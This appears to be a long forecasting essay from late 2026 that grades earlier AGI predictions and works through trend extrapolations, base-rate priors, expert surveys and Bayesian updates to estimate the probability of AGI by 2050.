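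The Brier score is a simple way to score such statements. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. "For sure" means a probability of 1, so if the year ends without superintelligence, Musk scores 1, the worst possible result. Forecasts of 50%, 10% and 2% would score 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0004. A single year without AGI can therefore expose extreme overconfidence, but it does little to show which of two low forecasts was better.

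Amodei's "2026 or 2027" is harder to grade because he offered it as what the line implied, not as what he believed, and 2027 hasn't started. Anthropic said more firmly in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its definition was close to Amodei's and included abilities that match those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. One commenter on jessicata's list noted that this requires only what a laureate could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks, not the discoveries that take years.

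Even on that reading, AI had not met the description by early December 2026. Models can do long software tasks and have gone well beyond the description in mathematics, but "most disciplines" includes a lot of work where they are still weak. Anthropic's forecast period has a few more months to run. Amodei also made a narrower claim, that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months of March 2025. In jessicata's judgement that claim has already failed, though commenters disagreed about whether he meant lines of code, the interpretation on which he could have been closest to right.

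OpenAI's forecast for 2026 was too cautious. It expected AI to be capable of making "very small discoveries" that year, and then Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. He was right or not far off, and his prediction was about a subject with checkable answers. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, made a much broader prediction and was wrong. He said that in 2026 AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen better, faster and more cheaply than a person.

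Many of the forecasts that jessicata collected are still open.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | End of 2027 | Something clearly superhuman in most respects, "very roughly" |
| Taylor G. Lunt | End of 2027 | AI will *not* substantially speed up software projects |
| Shane Legg | 50% within three years of 2025 | AGI |
| Andrew Critch | 75% by the end of 2028 | AI that can replace people more cheaply in most jobs, weighted by power |
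| Dwarkesh Patel | Median of 2028 | AI that does a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Median by the end of 2028 | Automated AI research, with over 95% of intellectual labour following a year later |

Four of these predictions point to 2028, but doing a firm's taxes is very different from replacing people in most jobs. A headline that "experts expect AGI by 2028" would combine the two. Lunt's prediction already looks doubtful, given how much code AI now writes inside AI companies, but at least it will be easy to check.

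### Has anybody's definition been met?

At least one explicit definition of AGI has been met. Victor Taelin, a programmer, defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could, and was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have it by the end of 2025. His company missed the date, but after the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, it would be hard to argue that his definition is still unmet.

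Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, used the same problem in his test for AGI. He said AGI should be able to invent its own conjectures and "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis", rather than just prove existing ones. The November proof was of an existing conjecture, so it did not meet his test.

AI does not yet meet the stricter definitions of AGI, including doing nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled humans and passing the tests that the Forecasting Research Institute and Grace and colleagues used. Even the forecasters with some of the shortest timelines still put such systems in the future. Somebody with a looser definition can reasonably call today's models AGI, but under that definition the forecast has already come true, and it doesn't help predict when AI will meet the stricter definitions.

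### AI 2027 and its curve

The best-known forecast for the next few years is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent, mostly during 2027. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

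A computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote the most detailed criticism of the model behind the dates, which predicted when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version extended METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% to ordinary exponential growth and 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take:

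4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets. The horizon becomes infinite by then, so it passes any threshold within four years from any starting level. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

titotal also objected that the model treated both the starting level and the 10% as known exactly, and that the arguments for the curve were thin. One argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two, which nobody had measured. Another pointed the wrong way. The forecasters had said that companies now release models sooner after training them, and took this as a reason to expect a steeper trend. But if companies used to wait seven months and now wait one, recent public releases are bunched together,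 and the line looks steeper than the underlying progress.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked titotal's draft for factual errors. He agreed to remove the argument about release dates and make several other changes, and a later version of the model treated the 10% as uncertain. He still disagreed with titotal about method and philosophy. In a separate reply to critics, the scenario's authors said they had nearly finished *AI 2027* before METR's report came out. They said they bent the line upward because progress had recently sped up, might speed up further, and would be helped by AI's contributions to research.

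titotal was right about the curve, and the forecast still did well at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found METR's 80% horizon moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the original model. That isn't much evidence for the curve. After ten months, steady doubling every 4.5 months takes 15 minutes to 70, and the accelerating curve takes it to 78. Opus 4.6, at a little over an hour, can't distinguish them. At 45 months, one curve gives 256 hours and the other gives infinity.

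In the same review, the team admits that a graph it had shared contained an error, and that the horizon was moving at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph's trajectory.

### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The team, now called the AI Futures Project, later replaced the model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

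| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shows how the parts of such a forecast combine. Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Three working years is about twelve doublings from a starting horizon of about an hour, so on a plain exponential the faster pace brings the forecast date forward by about a year and a half, and the lower threshold by another six months. The second change is more worrying because a strong model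 both raised the current level and lowered the threshold.

By August, the team had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about how far the trend bends can lead to "vastly different predictions". This was close to titotal's complaint. Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

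date = now + doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Those figures imply 4.2 doublings over 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. An uplift threshold is easier to defend than a time horizon because it measures what the company gains from the AI. But the present uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Starting from 1.2 would push the date back to May 2029.

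The full forecasts in August also had very different tails, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland worked in the same office and used the same model and data. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

### The shift in November 2026

METR's November assessment of Anthropic then changed the whole team's view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. This is a higher bar than AGI defined as matching skilled humans, because the AI must beat top experts.

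METR estimated that the pace had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

They used several methods to work out what followed:

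- A straight line through the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027 for the automated researcher.
- Extending Anthropic's own graph of how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to simulated histories in which AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 in November 2026, gives a median of February 2027. Requiring a speed-up of about 1.2 in May as well makes the date later, because the growth since then looks less steep.

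The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend on what happened at the leading AI companies over the past year, mostly at Anthropic. The restricted model has a further problem because it keeps only the histories that match what happened. The unrestricted model gave what happened less than a 4% chance, so the restricted one relies on the most unusual histories from a model that has just made a serious error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

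The 1.7 is also disputable. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for only 44% of the acceleration and extra research computing for most of the rest, the multiplier attributable to AI is about 1.36, which would have been a much smaller surprise.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the team moved its forecast in the right direction but too far. He puts the probability of an automated researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under", and would not be shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The criticism is fair, since the forecast moved so much on one document, but a company's statements about its own speed deserve less trust than an outside assessment, even a redacted one.

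The 35 to 65% for the end of 2027 is far above the 7% in the earlier table. Nearly all of the difference comes from the feedback of AI speeding up AI research. The 7% is based on a steady doubling time and on the missing abilities improving at roughly their present pace, while Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to supply those abilities within months. Their estimates are also conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown.

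One can combine the two views explicitly. Take a 40% chance of an automated researcher in 2027, a 50% chance that AGI follows before the year ends if there is one, and the table's 7% if there isn't:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 7% ≈ 24%

A 15% chance that a slowdown prevents it brings the result to about 20%. The 50% is the most debatable number, because an automated researcher that arrived in October would have very little time to invent, train and test whatever was missing.

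### Predicting the benchmark and predicting AGI

The sceptics' record is mixed too. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a LessWrong post from 2025, argued that METR's graph did not justify expecting AGI before 2030, but its author added "It looks like I was wrong!" in a 2026 note. The post had argued that the line had few points and that a one-month threshold was too low, because important new ideas can take as long as a PhD. It therefore put AGI somewhere between mid-2030 and 2040. It also objected to adding a further speed-up for AI coding tools, because METR's line should already include any effect they had on research, and adding more was no longer a straight-line argument.

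The note doesn't identify the mistake. The pace is the obvious candidate, since the author had said in the comments that progress seemed to be slowing. If a PhD takes four working years, or 8,000 hours, it is 7.6 doublings from 40 hours. The post's method now gives early 2029 at the faster pace and mid-2031 at the slower one. The author had also said that novel insights from language models would be persuasive, and some appeared in 2026. But the objection about what the line leaves out still applies, and the current forecasts of 2027 depend on progress speeding up beyond the line.

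Apart from the time horizon, the predictions *AI 2027* made for 2025 were uneven in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the score reached only 74.5%. It also predicted $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. That is a respectable record for such specific predictions. But these results don't test the scenario's best-known prediction, a rapid move from automated coding to superintelligence, because the scenario set that in 2027.

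Success at forecasting benchmarks should therefore raise our confidence in a forecaster's estimate of when a trend line will cross a threshold, but much less in their estimate of what happens after that. Schrittwieser's trend line was good, and so was METR's original projection, which put month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031 and now looks too slow. We can't infer from either forecast whether a system that reaches the threshold can run a department.

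There will soon be some evidence on that question. On present trends, a system will probably pass 80 hours in the first half of 2027 and a working month within the following year. If a system clearly passes 80 hours and clearly isn't AGI, a forecaster who started with the weights above should drop the 15% on that threshold and rescale the rest to about 29% for a month, 41% for a year and 29% for 100 years. If it also passes a month and still isn't AGI, the weights become about 58% for a year and 42% for 100 years. Writing these updates down now prevents the forecaster from raising the threshold after a system has passed it.

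## Setting a probability for 2050

Extending the line on METR's graph barely helps in setting a probability for 2050, because by then the line has passed every threshold anyone has proposed. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the slow end of the current estimates, it will double 41 times between now and the end of 2050. A 40-hour horizon would then grow to more than 40 billion working years, which is over a decade of labour for everyone now employed on Earth. A threshold of 100 working years is 12.3 doublings from 40 hours, so the trend would reach it by the end of 2050 as long as the doubling time averaged less than about 23 months.

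Most of the disagreements that mattered for 2026 therefore don't matter for 2050. The line crosses the threshold well before 2050 whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven, whether the threshold is a month or a century of work, and even if tests overstate performance in real work by a factor of 33. The probability depends instead on whether progress of this kind leads to AGI at all and whether it lasts long enough, neither of which the graph can show.

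### How wrong a 24-year forecast can be

The record of other technologies is relevant to the second question. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past trends predicted the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts. For each one, they picked a past date, fitted a trend to the previous six years of data, and compared the forecast with what happened up to 20 years later.

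In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes every year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here μ is the yearly trend, and the shock *n* has a standard deviation of *K*. A shock is permanent, so a lucky year leaves the whole later path lower. Someone who forecasts τ years ahead from *m* past yearly changes makes two errors. The future shocks add up, which contributes a variance of *K*²τ. The estimate of μ is also off, with a variance of *K*²/*m*, and an error in the slope grows with distance, so it contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. Together:

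error variance = *K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

METR's series runs from 2019 to 2026, which gives seven yearly changes. The bracketed term in the variance is 1 + 1/7, or 1.14, for a forecast one year ahead, and 24 + 576/7, or 106, for a forecast 24 years ahead. The typical error grows with the square root of this term, so it is nearly ten times as large at 24 years as at one. Shocks make up seven eighths of the variance at one year, but at 24 years more than three quarters of it comes from misjudging the slope.

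Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because a good year for a technology tended to follow another good year. Allowing for this raises the ratio from ten to about thirteen. Over the longest forecast periods, progress was also a little slower than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic, with *K* at roughly three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A horizon that doubles every seven months gains 1.7 doublings a year, so *K* would be about 1.3 doublings. The typical error in 2050 is then about 14 doublings by the simple formula and 18 with correlated shocks. Even with an error of 18 doublings, a factor of 260,000, the horizon has about a 94% probability of passing the longest threshold, because the middle forecast is 41 doublings and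 that threshold needs only 12.

That 94% isn't usable as it stands. The time horizon has improved faster than DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because they had not improved to a statistically significant degree, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. That made sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster partway through a trend doesn't know which group it will end up in. The calculation also assumes that errors scatter evenly around the trend, which is a poor model of a ceiling. It does show that ordinary ups and downs won't keep the line below the threshold until 2050, so something would have to stop the trend.

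### Two routes to AGI

A simple way to put the two questions into a forecast is to treat AGI as having two possible routes. Let *w* be the probability that the present trend reaches AGI before 2050. If it doesn't, AGI might still come from elsewhere, such as an approach nobody has thought of yet, with a chance *f* each year. Over the 24 years from the end of 2026:

P(AGI by 2050) = *w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − (1 − *f*)²⁴)

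With *f* at 1.5%, the other routes have a 30% chance of getting there in 24 years. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Weight on the present trend (*w*) | *f* = 0.5% a year | *f* = 1.5% a year | *f* = 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 51% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 72% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

The weight, *w*, affects the answer most. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 in the middle column adds 42 percentage points. The fallback rate matters a good deal to someone who doubts the present trend, but hardly at all to someone who trusts it.

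A forecaster can estimate *w* by multiplying two probabilities. They might give 75% to the claim that progress of the present kind would eventually produce every ability AGI needs and, if so, 80% to its lasting long enough to do so by 2050, which makes *w* 0.6. The first number depends on disputed questions, such as whether developers can turn today's models into systems that learn on the job and whether the slowest ability is improving at all. The second depends on how far growth in computing slows in the 2030s and whether AI can replace scarce researchers by then. The forecaster should barely change *w* if the doubling time turns out to be five months, but should cut it sharply if three generations of models show no improvement in learning on the job.

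A political decision could block both routes. If there is a 10% chance that governments stop AGI from being built until after 2050, the probability of AGI by 2050 falls from 72% to 65%. A five-year pause would lower it far less, since most of the paths that reach AGI do so well before 2050.

### Where a fallback rate could come from

The 1.5% is roughly what the crudest base rate gives. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked how likely AGI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not arrived.

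One answer is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely. After *N* failures, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is 1/(*N* + 2). Davidson counted 64 failed years by 2020, which gives 1/66, or 1.5%. On the same count, there will have been 71 by the end of 2026, which gives 1.4%. Each further failure lowers the estimated chance, so the total for the 24 years to 2050 is 25%, compared with 30% at a constant 1.5% a year.

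Davidson rejects this answer because Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half before any failures, which implies that the founders of the field had an even chance of building AGI in their first year. He replaced the one half with a smaller first-trial probability, 1/*X*. The yearly chance after *N* failures is then 1/(*X* + *N*). To choose *X*, he looked at other ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build, and at developments that transformed work. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000. With *X* at 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 was 4%, and the same formula gives about 6% for 2027 to 2050.

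Counting calendar years ignores the field's growth, so Davidson also defined a trial as a given percentage increase in total researcher-years or in the computing used to develop AI. His central estimate for 2036 rose to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing. Overall, he settled on 8% by 2036, with plausible choices giving 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Spread evenly over 16 years, 8% is about 0.5% a year and 18% is about 1.2%. A fallback rate of 1.5% is therefore slightly above his range, so the first column of the table is the better choice for a forecaster who trusts Davidson.

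Some readers reject the framework. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains it with diagrams, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy called the result "useless", arguing that AGI research has no clear first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated this objection. He argues that the trials needn't be real, because they only generate a distribution over how much total effort AGI will take, and other ways of generating one give similar answers. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help with the choice of *X*, which is a guess with a tenfold range and affects the answer more than anything else.

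Another objection is that the method gives implausibly high probabilities when applied to other technologies. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate ten-year forecasting. If ten such technologies each had an independent 8% chance of arriving within 16 years, the chance of at least one arriving would be 57%. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a post that put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1–2%, made the same objection to anyone who assigns 10% out of ignorance. Assigning 10% to nanotechnology, nuclear catastrophe and financial collapse as well would make something extraordinary nearly certain every decade. This is a good objection to a default of 10%, but it is weaker against Davidson's numbers, partly because hardly any of those other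 technologies has attracted a comparable effort.

The fallback rate applies only if the present trend has already failed. That failure would be evidence that AGI is hard to build, and investors might leave the field for years, as they have before. But the chips, the data centres and a much larger body of researchers would still exist, and these were absent for most of the years used to calculate Davidson's base rate. A range of 0.5% to 3% seems about right.

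### Equal chances of slower, on trend and faster

In an exchange with a reader on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested a quick way to set a probability. He wrote that AI could then do tasks of about six hours, and that this length was doubling about every five months, so it would reach months or years within five years. (Five years of doubling at that rate would in fact bring it to about twelve working years.) He argued that anyone who naively gave equal chances to progress being slower than the trend, roughly on it, or faster should conclude that AGI has a 66% chance of arriving within five to ten years. He saw no reason to put most of the probability on "much slower".

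Assigning equal chances is a problem because the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Splitting "slower" into somewhat slower, much slower and stopped gives five cases, and AGI arrives on time in two of them, so the same reasoning now gives 40%. Splitting "faster" instead would raise the probability.

A better version includes an estimate of how large the error could be. Suppose the trend points to AGI in seven and a half years, the middle of Alexander's range, and the true wait has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of that. If the possible waits follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of AGI is 66% within ten years, which happens to be Alexander's figure, and 95% by the end of 2050. If the likely error is a factor of three, the chances fall to 60% and 86%. His figure is therefore reasonable for someone whose only doubt is about the speed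 of progress. The argument works much better for 2050 than for the period he applied it to, because AGI still arrives by 2050 in most of the cases where progress is slower than the trend.

The reader replied that Alexander wasn't allowing for the basis of the prediction being wrong, which could add decades or even centuries. Widening the range of dates around the trend's estimate doesn't account for that possibility. If there is a 75% chance that the trend leads to AGI, the 66% drops to 50% and the 95% to 71%, before adding the chance of reaching AGI another way.

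### What happened to earlier long-range forecasts

People have been extending trend lines to predict AGI by mid-century for nearly forty years. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need 10 trillion operations a second, and predicted from the falling price of computing that a $1,000 personal computer would reach that speed by 2030. Prices fell faster than he expected. Graphics cards costing less than $1,000 passed that speed in about 2017, but computers containing them fell far short of a human mind.

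The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned in a similar way in 1999 and predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing a judge in conversation that it is human. In 2005 he predicted that the "singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence, would come in 2045. His prediction for 2029 looked eccentric for years but no longer does. But Moravec's case shows that cheap computing alone wasn't enough, so if Kurzweil is right about 2029, that would support his method only modestly.

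The most careful forecast of this type was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, whose median was in the early 2050s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI by averaging several guesses, or anchors. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and varied how long a stretch of work the system had to learn from. The largest was all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. She then projected effective compute, the measure Aschenbrenner later charted, to estimate when developers could afford the training.

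In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander found that most of this had held up surprisingly well. Progress did come from scaling, and Cotra roughly predicted the growth in spending. Her main error was about algorithms, which she assumed would become about 30% more efficient a year. The figure in later data was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, an easy task for which researchers had already found many of the improvements. She had also said that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, she predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

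GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. If AGI needs a trillion times as many, training compute would reach that level in about 22 years if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's later version of the model, its date for AGI moved to 2030. Cotra's original model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by then.

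*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method was unsound from the start, and that the problem was not just a single bad number. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but they fail when a step has no connection to reality. Over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor belongs to nematode worms, which the post considers irrelevant to how humans evolved. Alexander defends the method on the grounds that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the result. The post counters that a method that produces one absurd estimate gives no reason to trust its sensible-looking ones.

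The critics have a point about the threshold, because nobody has checked Cotra's anchors against an actual AGI. The corrected date of 2030 could be wrong in the same way as Moravec's, with the right trend but the wrong threshold. Still, her example is encouraging for a 2050 forecast in one respect. Correcting the error moved the date from the 2050s to 2030 and raised the chance of AGI by 2030 from under 10% to about a half. The chance by 2050 was already nearly a half, so it had much less room to rise.

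*Thoughts on short timelines*, published in late 2018, made the opposite mistake to Moravec's. It found no breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and concluded that the current rate of progress could not produce AGI in ten years. It said that a system that played many games well after training on one would count as ground-breaking. Language models soon transferred learning between tasks on a far larger scale. The ten years don't end until 2028, but the post's estimate of 1–2% already looks much too low. The post extrapolated from an impression of how often something impressive happened, not from a measured quantity, and it appeared just before the pace changed. One reader objected at the time that the computing used in the largest AI projects was growing about tenfold a year, which was the better indicator.

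### What experts expect

For well over a decade, surveys of researchers have put a 50% chance of human-level AI around mid-century. In 2012–13 the typical answer was 2040 to 2050. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave 2047, and the newest expert panel, from April and May 2026, has a median of 2050 if AGI arrives this century. The questions and respondents differed, so these results aren't a single series, but the date's stability is odd given how much the technology has changed.

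There have also been some large jumps despite this steadiness. Sarma and colleagues note that the 2047 figure was 13 years earlier than a survey only a year before had given, and that the date for automating every occupation moved by 48 years. They point out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing have all shifted towards earlier dates, and they regard this agreement between independent methods as stronger evidence than any one method. But the methods aren't very independent, because the people behind all three saw the same chatbots appear in the same year and many read each other's forecasts.

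The 2026 panel's answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, after accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on other kinds of question, also gave the Forecasting Research Institute an 80% chance of AGI this century, with a median of 2047. In the mixture formula, a 40% forecast requires a *w* of only 0.14 if the fallback rate is 1.5%, or about 0.32 if it is 0.5%. Either way, the typical expert seems to think the present trend probably won't lead to AGI before 2050. The panel's demanding definition of AGI could be part of the reason.

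The same experts have underestimated near-term progress. They expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed. They gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave an even chance by 2028. METR's newest results suggest it is already roughly 7 to 10 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

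This should raise the 40% by less than it might seem, because the pace of progress hardly matters for 2050, and an expert who was wrong about every benchmark in 2026 could still be right that benchmarks don't lead to AGI. On average, the panel also gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, though its median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Averages and medians can't be compared exactly, but many respondents apparently expect AI to transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI. The later date for AGI may therefore offer little reassurance to someone who cares mainly about AI's effects.

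### The case against a confident early date

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debates a colleague, Abram, who sees about a 50% chance that AI able to improve itself without limit will exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thinks that people who are confident of AGI within ten years rely on an unstated assumption that because AI systems keep succeeding at new tasks, they will soon succeed at truly novel ones. He asks what justifies that induction.

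His own view starts from human evolution, a very long search process with rich feedback that produced a whole set of algorithmic ideas. He thinks people have rediscovered only a few of them. He also distinguishes forming an idea oneself from copying it. A child works out what a chair is largely unaided and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model gets its concepts from people who already had them. He therefore doesn't count fluent performance as strong evidence that the ingredients of a powerful mind already exist, and he points to models' poor results on creative tasks and the vast amounts of data they need.

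Abram began with the school-levels argument that models had gone from elementary-school to graduate-school level in about six years, and that it would be an odd coincidence if they stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because humans wrote the training data. Abram agreed that this defeated the simple version of the argument, but said developers had already twice raised the limit set by human-written data, first by training models on people's judgements of their answers and then by training them on problems that a computer can grade. He also cited the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers trained models to about GPT-2's level on roughly as much language as a child encounters.

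Events have since undercut some of the evidence. Abram conceded in the debate that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error. In November 2026, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, with a computer checking every step of the proof. That makes it hard to maintain that models only recombine textbook mathematics. The complaint about data has held up better, and Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent training methods suggests that original ideas remain difficult where no program can check them.

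If Benson-Tilsen is right that AGI needs several more ideas, how much this affects the probability of AGI by 2050 depends on whether researchers can look for them all at once. For example, there might be five missing ideas, each with a 10% chance of being discovered in any year.

| How researchers find the five ideas | All found within 10 years | All found by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| In parallel | 12% | 66% |
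| One after another | 0.2% | 9% |

Both rows count against confident forecasts of AGI by 2029 or 2036, but they have different implications for 2050. If the ideas are separate, 24 years is enough time to find most of them. If each idea becomes visible only after the previous one is found, AGI is likely to come much later. Benson-Tilsen argues against confidence about the next ten years, and his argument is much stronger for that period than as a case against AGI by mid-century.

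Another participant compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because Abram could answer each shortcoming that was named while others remained unnamed. Abram's reply is the best argument for high odds by 2050. Developers who fail to fix a shortcoming can try again the next year, with more computing and better AI to help them, and they don't need to know the whole list in advance. Twenty-four years leaves time for many attempts, and is longer than the period since 2012, when neural networks began to dominate image recognition. In that period the field went from labelling photographs to proving famous theorems. Someone who gives AGI a low probability by 2050 has to think that at least one obstacle will remain after all those attempts, or that people will stop trying.

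That could happen, but it seems less likely than not. A *w* of 0.5 to 0.8 and a fallback rate between 0.5% and 1.5% give a probability of roughly 55% to 85% by 2050. The middle of that range, about 70%, is well above the expert panel's 40%, and most of the gap comes from trusting the present approach more than the panel does.

### What a missed 2026 changes

Barring a great surprise in the next few weeks, 2026 will end without AGI. How far this should lower the figure for 2050 depends on how strongly a forecaster expected otherwise. Let *a* be the chance they gave to AGI by the end of 2026, supposing that the present trend does reach it before 2050. By Bayes' rule, the miss changes the weight on the trend to:

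new *w* = *w* × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *w* × *a*)

The table starts from a *w* of 0.6 and a fallback rate of 1.5%, which gave 72% by 2050.

| Chance given to 2026 if the trend leads to AGI (*a*) | New *w* | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.59 | 72% |
| 20% | 0.55 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 60% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 39% |

The first row matches the February calculation of a little under 2% for AGI by the end of the year. A forecaster with that estimate has learned almost nothing from the miss and should keep the same 2050 figure. The last row is for a forecaster who was nearly sure of AGI by 2026. That person can't just move the date to 2028, because a theory that made 2026 almost certain has failed a test. Even if they were wrong only about the timing, they should have given 2026 less than 90%. Davidson makes the related point that seventy years without AGI is weak evidence against it in the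 near future, unless one had expected it to be easy from the start.

The year also brought evidence in the other direction. The time horizon kept doubling every few months, models began to show better judgement in choosing experiments, and AI helped settle the Riemann hypothesis. If such results were twice as likely in a world where the trend leads to AGI as in one where it doesn't, they would raise *w* from 0.55 to about 0.7 and the 2050 figure to about 80%, more than offsetting the effect of the miss in the second row.

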